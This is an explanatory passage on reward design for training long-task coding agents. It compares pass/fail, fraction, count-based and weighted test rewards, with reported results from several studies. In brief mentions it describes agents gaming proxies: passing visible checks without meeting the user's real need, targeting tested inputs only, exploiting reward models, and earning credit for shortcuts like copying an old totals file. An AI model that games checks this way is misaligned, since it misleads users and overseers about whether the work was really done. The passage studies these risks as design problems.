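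Tests that every rollout passes have no direct effect under either rule, because they add the same amount to every score and cancel out. The bias comes from tests that most rollouts pass but some fail. On a long task, tests for late stages usually have low pass rates because few rollouts get that far, so VeRPO would give them more weight. If no rollout reaches the last stage, its tests provide no training signal at any weight.

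The researchers tested several rewards on an 8-billion-parameter model that could revise each program up to three times. The table shows results on Codeforces competition problems, where results differed most between rewards.

| Reward | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Standard pass/fail | 31.6% |
| Pass/fail with VeRPO's other training changes | 34.7% |
| Fraction of tests only | 29.4% |
| Fraction of tests plus credit for a full pass | About 35% |
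| VeRPO's test weights only | 37.6% |
| VeRPO's test weights plus credit for a full pass | 40.4% |

Wang, Liu and colleagues report a gain of 8.8 points over standard pass/fail training. But the second row is a fairer control because it removes only the credit for individual tests. Over that control, the gain is 5.8 points on Codeforces and between 0.9 and 2.4 points on the other four benchmarks.

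The plain fraction reward did worse than standard pass/fail on three of the five tests, even though it left fewer groups without a signal. Between 60% and 70% of groups had no signal with pass/fail, while VeRPO kept that share below 25% for most of training. A reward can therefore give more groups a signal and still train the model toward the wrong priorities. On Codeforces, adding credit for a full pass brought the fraction reward back to about the level of the fairer pass/fail control.

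Weights based on pass rates can also magnify mistakes in the tests. If a test expects the wrong answer, correct programs fail it and only a program with the same mistake passes. Because few programs pass, VeRPO would give the test a large weight, as if it were hard. Before using the method on long tasks, a designer would need to examine the checks that few rollouts pass, since some may be faulty rather than difficult.

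### Counting checks instead of taking a fraction

*T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) scores an agent by the number of checks it passes, with each check worth the same in every task. If a check is worth 0.01, an agent that finishes a 10-check task earns 0.10, while one that passes half the checks in a 60-check task earns 0.30. Scoring by the fraction of checks passed would give them 1.0 and 0.50.

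Letting a task's maximum reward grow with its number of checks is meant to give harder tasks more influence on training. The agent doesn't choose its tasks, so it can't abandon a long one to collect easy credit elsewhere. But the number of checks also depends on how the task's author divides the work. If one author writes 30 checks for a report and another writes three for the same report, the first version offers ten times as much reward.

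This change matters because T1 trains on one rollout per task and uses a second model to estimate the expected score. A method that compares rollouts on the same task and divides by their spread would cancel the extra influence of long tasks, because rollouts that pass six and three checks would get the same advantages as rollouts that score 0.6 and 0.3.

T1 is one of the closer matches to multi-hour work. Its 122-billion-parameter agent can make more than 300 tool calls on a task, and one batch of rollouts uses hundreds of hours of machine time. An initial training campaign with a pass/fail reward never improved on the starting model. A later run with the count-based reward raised the number of Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks solved from 44 to 57 out of 89 (49.4% to 64.0%).

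These two runs may differ in more than the reward. Yang, Shi and colleagues converted one of their task collections from *TMAX*, and it could report only pass or fail. The count-based run used 15,000 other tasks, which they selected after an audit and whose verifiers report the result of each check. The researchers also made several changes to stabilise training. The comparison is encouraging for graded rewards on longer tasks, but it isn't a controlled test.

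### What the last check is worth

The next table compares how the rules divide the full reward for a finished task when the agent passes the tests in order.

| Reward | Share earned with half the tests | Share added by the last of 10 tests | Share added by the last of 40 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Fraction or count of tests | 50% | 10% | 2.5% |
| Squared fraction | 25% | 19% | 4.9% |
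| 1 for a pass + 0.25 × fraction | 10% | 82% | 80.5% |

Squaring the fraction of tests passed nearly doubles the reward for passing the last one, but that reward is still small when there are many tests. A separate bonus for finishing stays large however finely the designer divides the work. The bonus only affects groups where at least one rollout passes every test, while squaring also changes the reward differences between failed rollouts.

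Combining them could help with both kinds of group, but a larger reward for the failed rollout that got furthest doesn't always encourage the agent to keep going. In the earlier group with scores of 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, squaring the scores raises the advantage of the rollout that quit at 0.6 from +1.51 to +1.61.

A count or fraction also doesn't show which tests failed. An agent that passes 39 of 40 tests in a warehouse task may have missed a minor heading or reported on the wrong company. The designer can give an essential requirement more weight or make it a gate, so that failing it earns no reward. If every requirement were a gate, the reward would be pass/fail again.

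### Who decides what counts as progress

Someone has to define the checks before any of these formulas can work. Mehta and colleagues have experts write a specification with one or more checks for each stated requirement. This suits work that needs judgement about what matters, but it takes expert time for every task. The agent never sees the tests for the requested behaviour, so it can't simply write code that handles only the tested inputs. Experts can still forget a requirement or write a test that accepts only one of several good solutions.

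Hu and colleagues derive the stages from a known solution. Once they have written and reviewed a task generator, producing and checking a new task takes a median of 30 seconds of processor time. The grader compares files rather than the agent's commands, so two agents that reach the same state by different routes get the same score. The method requires tasks whose right answer the designer can construct in advance, so Hu and colleagues exclude tasks that use live services and open-ended requests to improve something.

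They also tested whether a language model could write the verifier without seeing the correct answer. A 9-billion-parameter model trained with these verifiers averaged 0.24 on their long-task test, compared with 0.25 with the original verifiers, which is too close to show a clear difference. But with the model-written verifiers, the training system discarded 88% of the groups because all the rewards within each group were equal, and each step took 22.3 GPU-hours instead of 16.7. Both runs used pass/fail rewards, so the result concerns the verifier and not the choice of milestones.

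Models can write many checks, but the checks need review. For T1, a language model judged each task on the quality of its instructions, verifier and solution. In one pass over 15,000 tasks, it accepted 5,902, marked 3,251 as borderline and rejected 5,847. A common reason to exclude a task is a hidden requirement, where the agent loses credit for missing something that was not in the instructions. The researchers repaired some instructions and repeated the review. Because the reviewer was also a model, it may miss the same problems as the model that wrote the tasks.

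A model can also score unfinished work without fixed milestones. This is useful when there is no test for an intermediate state, but the agent may learn to produce whatever the model scores highly. Wang, Liu and colleagues compared VeRPO with a 7-billion-parameter reward model. When each attempt was a single program, training with the reward model scored about 0.9 points lower on average than training with pass/fail rewards. When the agent could revise its program, training with the reward model became unstable and collapsed. The comparison covered one reward model on short programming tasks, so a better one might work, but the results show the risk of relying on a reward model.

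Designers could instead extract milestones from successful rollouts. This saves expert time and is likely to produce stages that the agent can reach, but collecting enough successes can take a long time. At the 3.2% pass rate of the untrained model in Tev-Gym, one success takes about 31 rollouts on average, or about 47 hours of agent time at 90 minutes per rollout.

Milestones taken from successful rollouts can also reward incidental choices and shortcuts. One agent may repair the data warehouse with a database query and another with a script. If the milestones are based on the first agent's commands, the second agent loses credit for an equally good method. If the agent in the only successful rollout copied an old file of totals, opening that file could become a milestone. Milestones based on verified results, such as a table with no duplicates, don't penalize different methods and make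 shortcuts easier to notice.

### When the visible checks all pass

Every check is a proxy for something the user wants, and an agent can pass the check without providing it. A test may show that a program got last month's totals right but not that it will work next month. More tests help, but they can't cover every future use, so even a pass/fail reward measures success imperfectly.

RefineRL addresses this problem after training by changing when the agent stops. In competitive programming, the agent can run a few public tests, but hidden tests decide whether its answer is correct. When a program passes the public tests, the agent still reviews it for remaining faults. It stops after eight programs in a row pass the public tests, or after 16 attempts in total.

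With the same trained model, this procedure solved 67.8% of the 175 problems in version 6 of LiveCodeBench, about five more problems than generating new programs until one passed the public tests, which solved 64.7%. Extra review seldom turned a correct program into an incorrect one. This happened in 0.5% of rounds and on 2.3% of problems.

These programs are short, and the agent can replace one without affecting anything else. In a multi-hour task, a late change can damage hours of earlier work, so the same approach would require saved copies and tests that catch new faults.
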